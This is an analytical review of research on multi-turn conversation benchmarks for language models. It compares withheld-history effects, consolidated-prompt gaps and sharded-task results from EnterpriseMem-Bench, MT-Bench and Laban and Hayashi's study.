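# Do single-turn benchmarks overstate how well language models handle conversations that depend on earlier turns?

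## What a single-turn benchmark measures and what it leaves out

Researchers compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are single-turn, meaning the model receives one message that contains everything it needs, such as an arithmetic problem or a question about a database. Its score is typically the share of messages it answers correctly. But people also have conversations with these models, in which they read a reply and then add a condition or ask about "the other one". Single-turn benchmarks don't include follow-up messages like these, so researchers have had to test separately how well the scores predict performance in conversation.

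### What the model receives

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The history is everything in the conversation before the current user message, including the model's own replies. A model keeps none of this history from one call to the next. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the full history again with every new message. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise calls each text request "independent and stateless". Anthropic's interface also accepts earlier replies that the programmer made up, so experimenters can give every model the same history.

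Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the application sends only the new message. This changes little except who holds the transcript. When a programmer chains stored responses at OpenAI, the company still bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as new input.

The transcript also has to fit in the context window, which is the largest number of tokens that one request can use, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes first. OpenAI gives 128,000 for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. When a conversation outgrows the window, or just becomes expensive, the application can cut old turns, summarise them, or save facts in a separate store and add them to later requests when they seem relevant. Product makers usually call the last method memory. With any of these methods, the model can use only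 the parts of the conversation that the application includes in the current request.

*Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (Tummalapenta and Addanki, 2026) presents a benchmark of database conversations built at JPMorgan Chase. In one conversation, the user writes "Show Apple revenue for 2022 and 2023", and then "Which year was higher?" The first turn is self-contained because the message names the company, the figure and the years. The second message names none of them, so its turn is history-dependent, meaning that no system can answer it correctly without information from an earlier turn.

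Tummalapenta and Addanki decide whether a turn is dependent by listing the facts it introduces and the facts it borrows. A turn is dependent if it borrows at least one fact and earlier turns supplied all the facts it borrows. "Which year was higher?" borrows four facts: the company, the measure, the older year and the newer year. The user's third message, which asks for net income in the newer year, borrows only the company and the year and introduces a new measure, so a dependent turn can also add to the request.

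A message can depend on earlier turns in several ways. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), which tests models that operate other software, distinguishes messages that leave out part of the needed information, messages that refer to their subject only by a pronoun or omit it, and messages whose missing information appeared more than two turns earlier.

In a stateless evaluation, the model sees only the current message. That is enough to answer the first Apple question, but on the second, even the best model can only guess or ask what the user means. A single-turn benchmark is a stateless evaluation made up entirely of self-contained turns. It measures how well a model responds to a complete request, and none of its items test how well the model uses earlier turns.

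### Three comparisons that all go by the name of a gap

Researchers who report a gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance may be subtracting quite different things.

One option is to send "Which year was higher?" twice, once with the Apple turn in front of it and once bare. Accuracy with the history minus accuracy without it is the withheld-history effect. The model, the question and the correct answer all stay the same, so the difference comes from access to information. A large effect is no disgrace to the model. It is what a well-made set of dependent questions ought to produce, and a strong model and a weak one can both drop to nearly nothing on the bare version. (The effect shrinks where a blind guess has a fair chance, as with a yes-or-no follow-up.)

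This comparison tests whether the system around the model delivers what the question needs. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding around it (the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and the setting in which people use it. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave differently, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. The paper is about whether deployed systems behave as their users need, but its argument applies directly here, because a better model will not fix an application that drops the Apple turn.

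The next comparison keeps the information fixed and varies only its delivery. An experimenter could ask in one message whether Apple's revenue was higher in 2022 or in 2023, and compare the answers with those from the two-turn version. A consolidated prompt is a single message that restates everything the user said over a conversation. The multi-turn gap is the score on the consolidated prompt minus the score when the same information comes over several turns. By the last turn the model has received the same facts either way, so missing information cannot explain a difference. The gap therefore reflects how well the model finds the earlier facts, combines them, and handles its own intermediate replies, which exist only in the multi-turn version.

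The comparison that bears most directly on the model is between its score on a complete request and its score on the same request split across several turns. Splitting a request changes its wording, so a poor split could lower the score even if spreading the request over several turns had no effect. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran both versions on a common set of tasks. They objected that earlier work had treated multi-turn tests as a separate kind of task, which ruled out a direct comparison.

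A model's scores on a single-turn benchmark and a different, multi-turn one are not enough to determine why the scores differ, although this comparison is the most tempting because it needs no new experiment. Suppose a model gets 90% on a set of self-contained database questions and 60% on a set of database conversations. The 30-point gap could come from history that the test never supplied, poor handling of the history it did supply, larger databases, harder queries or stricter grading.

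Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *TurnWise* that many conversational benchmarks don't separate how well a model handles conversation from how well it answers questions in general, and their results illustrate the problem. They took questions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark, and placed related but self-contained requests before them to make conversations of up to eight user messages. A judge model then compared each tested model's final answer with GPT-4's answer to the question alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, won 18.7% of these comparisons, and GPT-5 Chat won 83.5%. The judge also compared each model's answers in conversation with the same model's answers to the question alone, where 50% would mean no difference. For both models, the answers given in conversation won 40.2% of the time. Conversation therefore made both models' answers worse by about the same amount,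 and the gap between their scores against GPT-4 mostly reflects how well they answered questions in the first place.

### Follow-ups that a judge can grade one at a time

Multi-turn tests for chat models date back to at least 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. According to *Orca 2* (2023), a report on two small language models, the second message is the same whatever the model answered to the first, and GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10.

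In one writing item the user first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then tells the model to rewrite its response with every sentence starting with the letter A. In a mathematics item the user defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for an x such that f(x) = 0. (The first answer is 0, so a model that looks back at its own reply already has its solution.)

Laban and Hayashi call tests of this kind episodic. The turns may relate to one another, but the conversation divides into subtasks that a grader can evaluate in isolation. The follow-ups still depend on earlier turns. Nobody can solve f(x) = 0 without knowing f or rewrite a response they have not seen, so scores on such items should fall sharply if the history is removed. But the model does not have to assemble one request from pieces scattered over several messages. The Hawaii task is complete when the user first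 states it, and the second message adds a new and equally complete task. Laban and Hayashi contrast this with underspecified requests, where the user begins with part of what they want and each later detail changes the whole solution. They argue that episodic tests therefore overestimate how well models do in conversation.

Their evidence for this is a translation experiment. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate a ten-sentence German document into English, either all at once or two sentences per turn, with an instruction to translate everything so far. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in the single-message version and 42.1 over several turns; GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. Neither model scored lower over several turns, whereas every model in the main experiment did on every task. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to the fact that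 a model can translate sentence by sentence and never needs to revise. That seems right, though they add that BLEU misses much of what makes a document coherent, and the experiment covers only one task and two models. It shows that splitting a task into turns can be harmless when the task divides cleanly, but doesn't measure how much MT-Bench overstates a model's ability.

The difference between MT-Bench's first-turn and second-turn scores doesn't measure a multi-turn gap either, because the two turns ask different questions. The 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 model scored 6.69 on first turns and 5.60 on second turns, a drop that the *Orca 2* report attributes to a lack of conversations in the training data. But in the same results, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a model of the same size that its developers had tuned for dialogue, dropped almost as much, from 7.17 to 6.11, so harder second questions could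 explain both drops.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two later benchmarks. MT-Bench++ extended the dialogues to eight turns, and MT-Eval sorted 1,170 queries by whether the user follows up on a reply, refines a request, expands on a topic or asks the model to recall something. Graf and colleagues report that models are now saturating both MT-Bench and MT-Eval, so these tests are becoming less useful for measuring the remaining gap.

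### How often real requests depend on earlier turns

How much this matters depends on how often users write messages that rely on earlier turns. The most direct count is in Tannenbaum's *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of what the last user message in a real conversation contains and what it leaves out. Tannenbaum used two collections of English conversations with at least two user messages each. One is a proprietary set of 670 commercial conversations, and the other is 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset for which 1,389 of the recruited participants talked to various models, sometimes with instructions to discuss values or controversial subjects. He examined only the users' messages.

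Simple word-matching rules search each message for nine kinds of detail: price, location, use case, required attribute, time, alternatives, correction, comparison, and a demand for explanation or evidence. Let D be the kinds found in the final message and S the kinds found anywhere in the earlier messages. Then S ∖ D is what a reader of the final message alone would miss, and D ∖ S is what the final message adds. In Tannenbaum's invented example, a shopper asks for a light laptop for travel, then gives a budget and asks for Linux support, and finally rejects a suggestion and asks which is better. Here S contains use case, required attribute and price, and D contains correction and comparison, so the final message adds two kinds of detail and repeats none.

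| Final user message | Commercial | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a kind of detail present earlier | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| Adds a kind of detail absent earlier | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Does both | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Contains every kind in the conversation (where there is any) | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| Lacks an earlier kind, in conversations of two user messages | 36.5% | 26.3% |
| Lacks an earlier kind, in conversations of five or more | 72.2% | 71.0% |

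So in roughly half of these conversations, someone who replayed only the last message would lose a budget, a use case or some other detail that the user had given. Endings like "thanks" do not explain this, because the figures in the first row are still 50.5% and 45.2% when conversations with very short endings are excluded. A cruder measure is the share of the conversation's distinct content words that appear in the final message, and its median was about 36% in both collections. Tannenbaum gives it little weight because picking the same number of words at random from the conversation would yield about 35%, so the share is low mainly because final messages are short.

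The figures in the first row do not measure how often a model would get the final message wrong without the history. The user may have since dropped a missing detail, or it may no longer matter, and word-matching cannot identify these cases. The rules can also handle negation incorrectly or miss a preference that the user worded differently. The commercial conversations are not a random sample. Most importantly, Tannenbaum states that he did not rerun any prompts, so the study does not measure how the history changes answers. He proposes testing this by keeping the final message and the model fixed and comparing answers with the full history, with only the user's messages, and with no history.

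For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) sampled 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and had GPT-5 classify the messages after the first. It classified 36.4% as new, self-contained requests, 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback on an earlier turn ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% as follow-ups without such feedback. That would make nearly two thirds of later messages dependent on earlier turns to some degree, though Huang and colleagues point out that many of the follow-ups with feedback depend only on the user's earlier messages, not on the model's replies. They also had four models answer with and without the conversation history. For all four, a GPT-5 judge clearly preferred the answers given with the history.

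In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. New requests made up 40.4% of all messages, which is 55% of those after the first. The 55% probably includes a good many messages that depend on earlier turns, because the scheme has no category for follow-up questions. Apart from praise, a later message counts either as a retry of the earlier request or as new, so "Which year was higher?" would count as new. Jin and colleagues also report that WildChat conversations average only 2.54 turns, so the longer ones that Huang and colleagues sampled are not typical. Tannenbaum's figures for two user messages, 36.5% and 26.3%, are likely the better guide to a conversation of ordinary length.

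## What happens when the history is withheld

Tummalapenta and Addanki built EnterpriseMem-Bench, the benchmark that contains the Apple conversation, to measure how much worse a database assistant performs when it discards earlier turns. It has 300 conversations with 1,400 turns in total. The questions concern a Czech bank's loans, the annual accounts of 20 large American companies, and the sales orders in a widely used practice database called Northwind. In 90 of the conversations, the user asks a single question. Another 120 average four turns, and the remaining 90 have nine or ten.

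The models answer by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program runs the model's query and a reference query, and counts the answer as correct only if both return the same values, in any row order. Execution accuracy is the share of correct answers.

### A benchmark in which every follow-up needs the history

One author wrote all the questions and reference queries as templates, and a script filled in the company, customer or region. While writing the templates, the same author marked a turn as history-dependent if its wording had gaps or used phrases such as "them" and "that year". Every turn after the first was marked this way, so the benchmark has 1,100 dependent turns and 300 self-contained ones. Real conversations are more mixed, since over a third of the later messages that Huang and colleagues examined were self-contained. Without self-contained questions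 late in a conversation, the benchmark can't separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of its dependence on earlier turns.

Tummalapenta and Addanki tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2) and three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) under five conditions. Every condition included a description of the database and some guidance on querying it.

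- The stateless condition adds only the current question.
- The two-turn window adds the previous two turns.
- The five-turn window adds the previous five.
- The retrieval condition has the five-turn window plus the three stored turns closest in meaning to the current question, which may come from other conversations.
- The hint condition has all of that plus one handwritten tip about the database, such as how to compute a sales total.

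To compare the conditions they define a Memory Benefit Score. If EX_c(t) is the execution accuracy at turn t under condition c, and A is the stateless condition, then

MBS_c(t) = EX_c(t) − EX_A(t).

Every turn after the first depends on earlier turns, so this measure is the withheld-history effect calculated separately for each position in the conversation. The first turn has no history to withhold, so the effect there should be about zero. With the two-turn window, it was between −0.4 and +1.0 points.

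### Accuracy with and without the history

Without the history, the models correctly answered 67.0% to 73.0% of first turns, 0.5% to 5.7% of second turns, and no third turns. With the two-turn window, they correctly answered 87.6% to 100% of third turns. Across all 1,400 turns, accuracy was 15.3% to 19.0% without the history and 74.5% to 86.4% with the two-turn window.

When the history is withheld, nearly all of the drop in accuracy happens at the second turn, the first that depends on an earlier one. Tummalapenta and Addanki describe a collapse to zero by the third turn, but accuracy doesn't stay at zero afterwards. GPT-5.2 got 13.3% of sixth turns right without any history.

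The overall stateless scores mostly reflect the share of turns that are self-contained. GPT-5.2 scored 19.0% across all 1,400 turns. It answered 219 of the 300 first turns correctly (73%), which contributed 15.6 points to that score, and the 1,100 dependent turns contributed the other 3.4. If half of the turns had been self-contained, the same model would have scored about 39%.

The accuracy on dependent turns alone is more informative. Tummalapenta and Addanki publish accuracy by turn number, and the lengths of the conversations imply how many turns there are at each position: 210 at each of turns two to four, 90 at each of turns five to nine, and 20 at turn ten. (This assumes that each of the 120 shorter conversations has exactly four turns. Weighting the published figures by these counts reproduces the overall scores for all five models.)

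| Model | First turns, no history | Dependent turns, no history | Dependent turns, two-turn window | Withheld-history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 4.3% | 90.1% | 86 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 4.1% | 89.5% | 85 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.7% | 4.4% | 87.3% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 1.2% | 80.4% | 79 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.0% | 2.0% | 76.3% | 74 points |

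Tummalapenta and Addanki argue that question difficulty cancels out of the Memory Benefit Score because both accuracies come from the same turns. That can't be right when one accuracy is close to zero, because the subtraction then leaves the other almost unchanged, including the effect of difficulty. With the two-turn window, for example, all five models drop to between 62% and 70% at turn five and recover at turn six. The Memory Benefit Score drops with them, although nothing about the history has changed.

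### Why a better model would not help

The templates show why the models fail without the history. The question "Which year was higher?" appears word for word in conversations about different companies. In the stateless condition the model receives the same prompt in each of them, so its chance of giving any particular answer is the same in all of them. Its expected accuracy on that question therefore cannot exceed the share of those conversations that have the most common correct answer. Supplying the history raises this limit to 100%, because the company and the years then determine the answer.

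For a request such as "Now show net income for those same two years", the correct answer is a pair of figures that differs from company to company. If the 20 companies came up equally often, a model that always guessed Apple could be right at most one time in twenty, and only if it also guessed the years. "Which year was higher?" is easier to guess, because there are few plausible years and the same one can be correct for many companies. The scores fit this. In the nine-turn version of the Apple conversation, the even-numbered turns ask which year was higher and the odd-numbered ones ask for figures. Without history, GPT-5.2 scored between 5.2% and 13.3% on turns two, four, six and eight, and at most 1.1% on turns three, five, seven and nine. (These scores also include the other two databases, so guessing is a likely explanation rather than a proven one.)

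A person who received "Which year was higher?" without the earlier turns would ask what it referred to. The benchmark gives no credit for asking, because the instructions require the model to return only SQL and the grader compares query results. Sonnet 4.5 wrote explanatory text before its query 60 times, all in the stateless condition and mostly on even-numbered turns. Each of these answers counted as an error.

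The near-zero scores therefore result from what the system sends to the model. A model released next year would face the same ceiling, and the differences between 1.2% and 4.4% in the table are weak evidence of which model is better. Tummalapenta and Addanki agree that this is a failure of memory and not of SQL writing, and they conclude that such an assistant must be given at least a short window of recent turns when deployed. They are right, but this is a minimum requirement, since no application can hold a conversation without those turns. The practical risk is that an application will cut or summarise the history and lose something needed to answer the next question.

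### What the models received along with the history

The two-turn window gave the model facts borrowed from earlier turns as well as two turns of conversation. The testing program takes the benchmark's list of the facts that each question borrows, looks up their values in the stored turns, and puts them in a separate block of the prompt, with instructions to treat them as authoritative. The stored values also come from the benchmark, whose templates record what each turn establishes, so they should be correct even if the model's own earlier query was wrong.

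A model given "Apple", "revenue", "2022" and "2023" alongside the question "Which year was higher?" barely needs the conversation history. These details are close to an oracle state summary, which is a correct summary of the current facts supplied by the experimenter. Every condition except the stateless one included such details.

The effects of 74 to 86 points therefore combine the benefit of having the conversation with the benefit of having the relevant facts picked out. In a real product, nobody labels the user's message with the earlier facts it depends on, so the model or the software around it has to work them out. Tummalapenta and Addanki could have separated these two benefits by testing the window without the looked-up values, and the values without the window, but all four of their memory conditions used both. Their results show that models answer dependent questions well when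 given the history and a correct list of what matters in it, but not how well they would do with the history alone.

The window also contains the model's recent queries and a summary of their results, but not the reasoning behind them. Earlier queries serve as examples of which tables to join and how to format the output, which can help even when a question doesn't depend on facts from earlier turns. In earlier runs without reasoning, the Claude models put text before their SQL in roughly 26% to 45% of stateless answers, and Tummalapenta and Addanki suggest that seeing earlier queries was enough to stop this. With reasoning on, as in the results above, this error was rare or absent even without history, so it explains little of the effect.

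### Why two turns were enough

In the long Apple conversation, the ninth message is "And total liabilities?" The company and the years come from the first turn, so Tummalapenta and Addanki state that a model could answer only with a deep enough window or effective retrieval. Their results contradict this, since the five models got between 74.4% and 96.7% of ninth turns right with the two-turn window.

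The likely reason is that each query repeats the facts it uses. In the seventh message, the user asks for total assets "for those years", and a correct query has to name Apple, 2022 and 2023. That query is still in the window at turn nine, so the model can copy the company and the years from it. A fact can stay available this way through a conversation of any length, as long as it is used again every few turns. Results with a five-turn window confirm that the two-turn window left out little that mattered. The longer window changed overall accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.5 points for four of the models and lowered GPT-5 mini's by 7.4.

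In a harder test, a fact would appear once, go unused for many turns, and then be needed to answer a question. Tests of long-term memory work this way, but EnterpriseMem-Bench mostly doesn't.

Short dependencies are common in other conversations too. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared the reference queries for the 4,298 sequences of student-written database questions they collected in *SParC*, and found that most questions depend on material from within three turns. Huang and colleagues gave four models only the most recent exchange of a real conversation. By their criterion, which tolerates small losses, all four models stayed on topic as well as they did with the full history, and three gave answers of comparable quality. GPT-5 judged the quality, and one of the researchers agreed with 74 of the 80 verdicts they checked.

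### Whether the first-turn scores were too optimistic

GPT-5.2's first-turn accuracy of 73% is the closest thing in this study to a single-turn benchmark score. That score is far too high as a forecast for an application that drops the history, since the model got only 19.0% of all turns right without it. With the two-turn window, the model got 90% of dependent turns right, so the first-turn score was, if anything, too low. The other four models were also more accurate on dependent turns with the window than on first turns, by between 8 and 19 points.

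The turns are not matched for difficulty, so higher scores on later turns do not show that conversation makes models better at SQL. For example, picking the higher of two years is easy once the model can see the previous query. Of the 300 first turns, 90 come from conversations with only one question, and the published scores by turn do not separate these from the openings of longer conversations. GPT-5.2 got 81 first turns wrong. All 81 could be among the 90 single questions, in which case it answered the first question of every longer conversation correctly, and 90% on the later turns would be a decline. Tummalapenta and Addanki did not also test the dependent questions as consolidated prompts, so their results do not show how large the multi-turn gap is.

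The five models rank in almost the same order on first turns as on dependent turns with history, with only the bottom two swapped. But the first-turn scores span 6 points, while the dependent-turn scores span 14. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 are within 2 points of each other on first turns, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 questions, but 13 points apart on dependent turns.

Most of that difference comes from the company accounts, where Sonnet 4.6 trailed its predecessor by 17.2 points with the two-turn window, compared with 7.3 on the sales orders and 5.1 on the bank loans. Tummalapenta and Addanki call this a regression between generations but don't identify its cause. Forgetting seems unlikely, because across all three databases Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4% of second turns right and 95.2% of third turns, which need the history just as much. Its errors were valid queries that returned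 the wrong result, a category that would include a query with the right year and an extra column.

The templates also make the sample effectively smaller than 1,100 dependent turns, because those turns probably come from a few dozen question patterns filled in with different names. If a model misreads one pattern, or if the reference query for it is debatable, the same error repeats across many conversations. That could explain why all five models had trouble at turn five. Tummalapenta and Addanki also ran each combination of model, condition and question only once, which matters little for an effect of 80 points but does matter for differences of two or three points.

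### Retrieval and hints help some models and hurt others

The overall accuracies, in per cent, give little evidence that older turns and background knowledge help beyond the gain from recent turns.

| Model | No history | Two turns | Five turns | Five turns and retrieval | Five turns, retrieval and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
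| GPT-5 mini | 18.1 | 83.2 | 75.8 | 81.4 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.3 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved at every step, gaining less than 3 points in total. Three of the other four models ended with lower scores than they had with two turns.

For the Claude models, Tummalapenta and Addanki report changes in accuracy on individual databases that are larger than the averages. The effect of adding retrieval ranged from a 12.6-point drop (Sonnet 4.6 on company accounts) to a 4.5-point gain (the same model on bank loans). Adding the hint raised Opus 4.6's accuracy by 14.1 points on company accounts and lowered it by 10.8 on bank loans. Tummalapenta and Addanki recommend the two-turn window as the default for mixed work, and more elaborate memory only where a test on the actual workload shows a gain.

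They attribute the losses to retrieved text biasing the model's output, whether or not the text is relevant. The store of past turns covers every conversation the system has handled so far in the run, so a search for turns similar to "Which year was higher?" can return the same question about another company, along with that company's query. It can also return an earlier turn of the current conversation whose facts the user has since replaced. A window of recent turns avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

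This explanation is plausible, but Tummalapenta and Addanki did not test it in the retrieval condition, where it applies. Their benchmark pairs each dependent turn with a second reference query that would be correct for a neighbouring conversation, so an answer that matches it can reveal that a model has mixed up two companies. They report that none of 250 wrong answers by Sonnet 4.6 on the company accounts matched this second query. But those answers came from the two-turn window, which involves no retrieval from other conversations, so there was little chance of a mix-up to detect. The number 250 is also hard to reconcile with their other figures for that database, which imply about 108 errors.

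### The effect of reasoning settings

Many current models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering, and programmers can turn this up, down or off. Tummalapenta and Addanki write that the GPT-5 models reason by default and the Claude models don't. To compare the two companies' models on equal terms, they switched reasoning on for Claude, and they tested the two-turn window with it on and off.

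| Model | Without added reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 85.5% | 5.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.6% | 74.5% | 14.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 77.6% | 18.9 points |

Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.2 by 27.7 points without reasoning and by 8.8 points with it. Tummalapenta and Addanki infer that the settings caused much of the apparent gap between the companies in earlier comparisons. The gains also mean that a model's accuracy on dependent turns can change even when the history is the same.

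However, the settings were probably still not equal. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-5.2*, gives the model's default reasoning effort as "none", as does *GPT-5.2*, the OpenAI reference page that lists the exact version tested. According to the guide, the model accepts a temperature, which controls how random the output is, at this setting, whereas Tummalapenta and Addanki write that GPT-5.2 does not accept one. They are right about GPT-5 mini, since Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* states that all models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort.

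Tummalapenta and Addanki mention no reasoning effort setting for GPT-5.2. If they left it at the default, GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring model in the study, ran without reasoning while the Claude models ran with it. Its 0.9-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 would then understate the difference under equal conditions, and its 90% on dependent turns would show that a model can use recent history well without reasoning. The effort setting does not affect the near-zero scores without history, because reasoning cannot recover a company name that is not in the prompt.

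### Why other tests find smaller effects

Withholding the history lowers the average score less when only some turns depend on it. If the history makes no difference to the other turns, the average drop is the drop on dependent turns multiplied by their share of all turns. For GPT-5.2 on EnterpriseMem-Bench, 78.6% of turns are dependent and the score on them drops by 86 points, which gives the observed average drop of 67 points, from 86.4% with the history to 19.0% without it.

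*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for systems that search a document collection before they answer, has far fewer questions that depend on earlier turns. The experimenters ran each search twice, once with only the user's last message and once after a model had used the history to rewrite that message as a self-contained question. Elser, the best of the three search methods, found 58% of the relevant passages with the last message alone and 64% with the rewritten question, when the largest number of search results was counted. According to the follow-up benchmark *MTRAG-UN* (2026), only 17.7% of the questions in *MTRAG* need rewriting to stand alone, compared with 45.7% of its own. Even an 86-point effect on that 17.7% would average only about 15 points across all the questions.

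Missing history also harms search less than it harms query writing, because a message that lacks the subject may still contain words that match the right passage. *MTRAG-UN* found that rewriting questions helped even when they already stood alone, though less, so rewriting does more than restore missing facts.

The effect can also be small because the model makes poor use of the history it does receive. Yu and colleagues tested a neural network from before the era of large language models on their students' questions, with and without the previous question as extra input. Without it, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 16.9%, and the share of conversations with every answer correct fell from 5.2% to 1.1%. A drop of 3.3 points might look like evidence that the history hardly mattered. But even with the previous question available, the network's accuracy in a separate set of conversations was 38.6%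 on first questions, 11.6% on second questions and 1.1% from the fourth question on. It had little accuracy to lose on the questions that needed the history. (Later questions in *SParC* also tend to require more complex queries, so lost context is not the only reason for that decline.)

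## The same task in one message or spread over several

A model can also do worse because the facts arrive over several messages, even if it receives all of them. Laban and Hayashi measured this by running the same tasks in one message and over several turns. They released their paper in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It won a Best Paper Award there, according to the project's web page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

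### How one problem becomes a conversation

Their tasks come from existing single-turn benchmarks. In one item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. (Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 per hour and needs five hours.) Laban and Hayashi split this into five pieces, which they call shards. In substance they are:

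1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A sharded task is a single-turn task split up like this, with the pieces revealed one per turn. The first piece states the goal. Each later piece adds one detail, and these pieces must make sense in any order. Together, all the pieces must contain everything in the original that affects the answer. After four pieces, a sensible answer to Jay's problem is three hours. The fifth piece changes the answer to five hours, so a model that has already answered must redo the calculation, not just add to it.

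A language model proposed how to split each task into pieces, and Laban and Hayashi tested whether the split had lost any information. They ran each original task ten times, the pieces joined into one message ten times, and the joined pieces in shuffled order ten times. They kept a task only if both joined versions scored at least 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers also read every remaining task and edited the pieces where necessary.

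This produced about 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing SQL queries, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Answers to the first four kinds score 100 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Captions get a BLEU score, and a language model grades the summaries.

### Five ways to deliver the same information

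The user simulator, which plays the user in the test conversation, is GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that receives all the pieces and the conversation so far. At each turn it picks the piece that fits best, such as one that answers the tested model's last question, and rewords it. Captions and summaries don't need this simulator, because their pieces are tables, page titles or batches of documents. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini also checks whether the tested model has attempted an answer. If it has, a scoring program checks the answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out.

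Laban and Hayashi compare five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original task in one message |
| CONCAT | All the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list |
| SHARDED | At most one new piece per turn |
| RECAP | A SHARDED conversation, then a message that repeats everything the user said |
| SNOWBALL | One new piece per turn, together with all the earlier ones |

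FULL is the ordinary benchmark score. CONCAT presents the pieces, with the same wording, in a single turn, so a low CONCAT score would mean that the splitting had damaged the task. The multi-turn gap is the CONCAT score minus the SHARDED score. RECAP and SNOWBALL test whether models fail because they have to collect facts from several messages. If that were the only cause, repeating the facts in one message should fix the problem.

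The main experiment tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED conditions. Each model attempted each task ten times in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Two models were not run on the summary task because it did not fit in their context windows. All the tasks need fewer than 20,000 tokens and most need fewer than 8,000, so very long inputs can't explain the results.

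### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same task can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of one task, Laban and Hayashi define

- average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile.

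They calculate each measure for every task separately and then average over the tasks.

Suppose ten runs of a summary task spread over a conversation score 10, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 80. The average is 50. The 90th percentile is 80 and the 10th is 10, so aptitude is 80 and unreliability, the gap between them, is 70. Now suppose the same task in one message scores 60 twice, 70 six times and 80 twice. The average is 70, aptitude is again 80, and unreliability is 20. Spreading the task over a conversation lowered the average by 20 points, although the best runs scored just as high.

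These measures are harder to interpret on pass-or-fail tasks. With ten runs, two successes are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough to bring the 10th percentile down to 0. A model that solves a problem in two to eight of the ten runs therefore gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Even a model with a 30% chance of success in each run would get two or more successes about 85% of the time, so high aptitude here means only that the model can sometimes solve the problem.

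The measures do show whether failures are concentrated in particular problems. In an example from Laban and Hayashi, a model solves nine of ten problems every time in the FULL condition, so its average is 90. In conversation, the average falls to 60. If the model solves six problems every time and the other four never, aptitude falls to 60 and unreliability stays at 0. If it solves the same nine problems, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, aptitude stays at 90 and unreliability rises to 90. Restarting the conversation would probably help only in the second case.

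### How far the scores fell

The table gives the average scores for each task, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Multi-turn gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 15 |
| SQL queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 45 |
| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 39 |
| Mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 26 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 12 |
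| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 7 |
| Average of the six | 65.7 | 63.2 | 39.3 | 24 |

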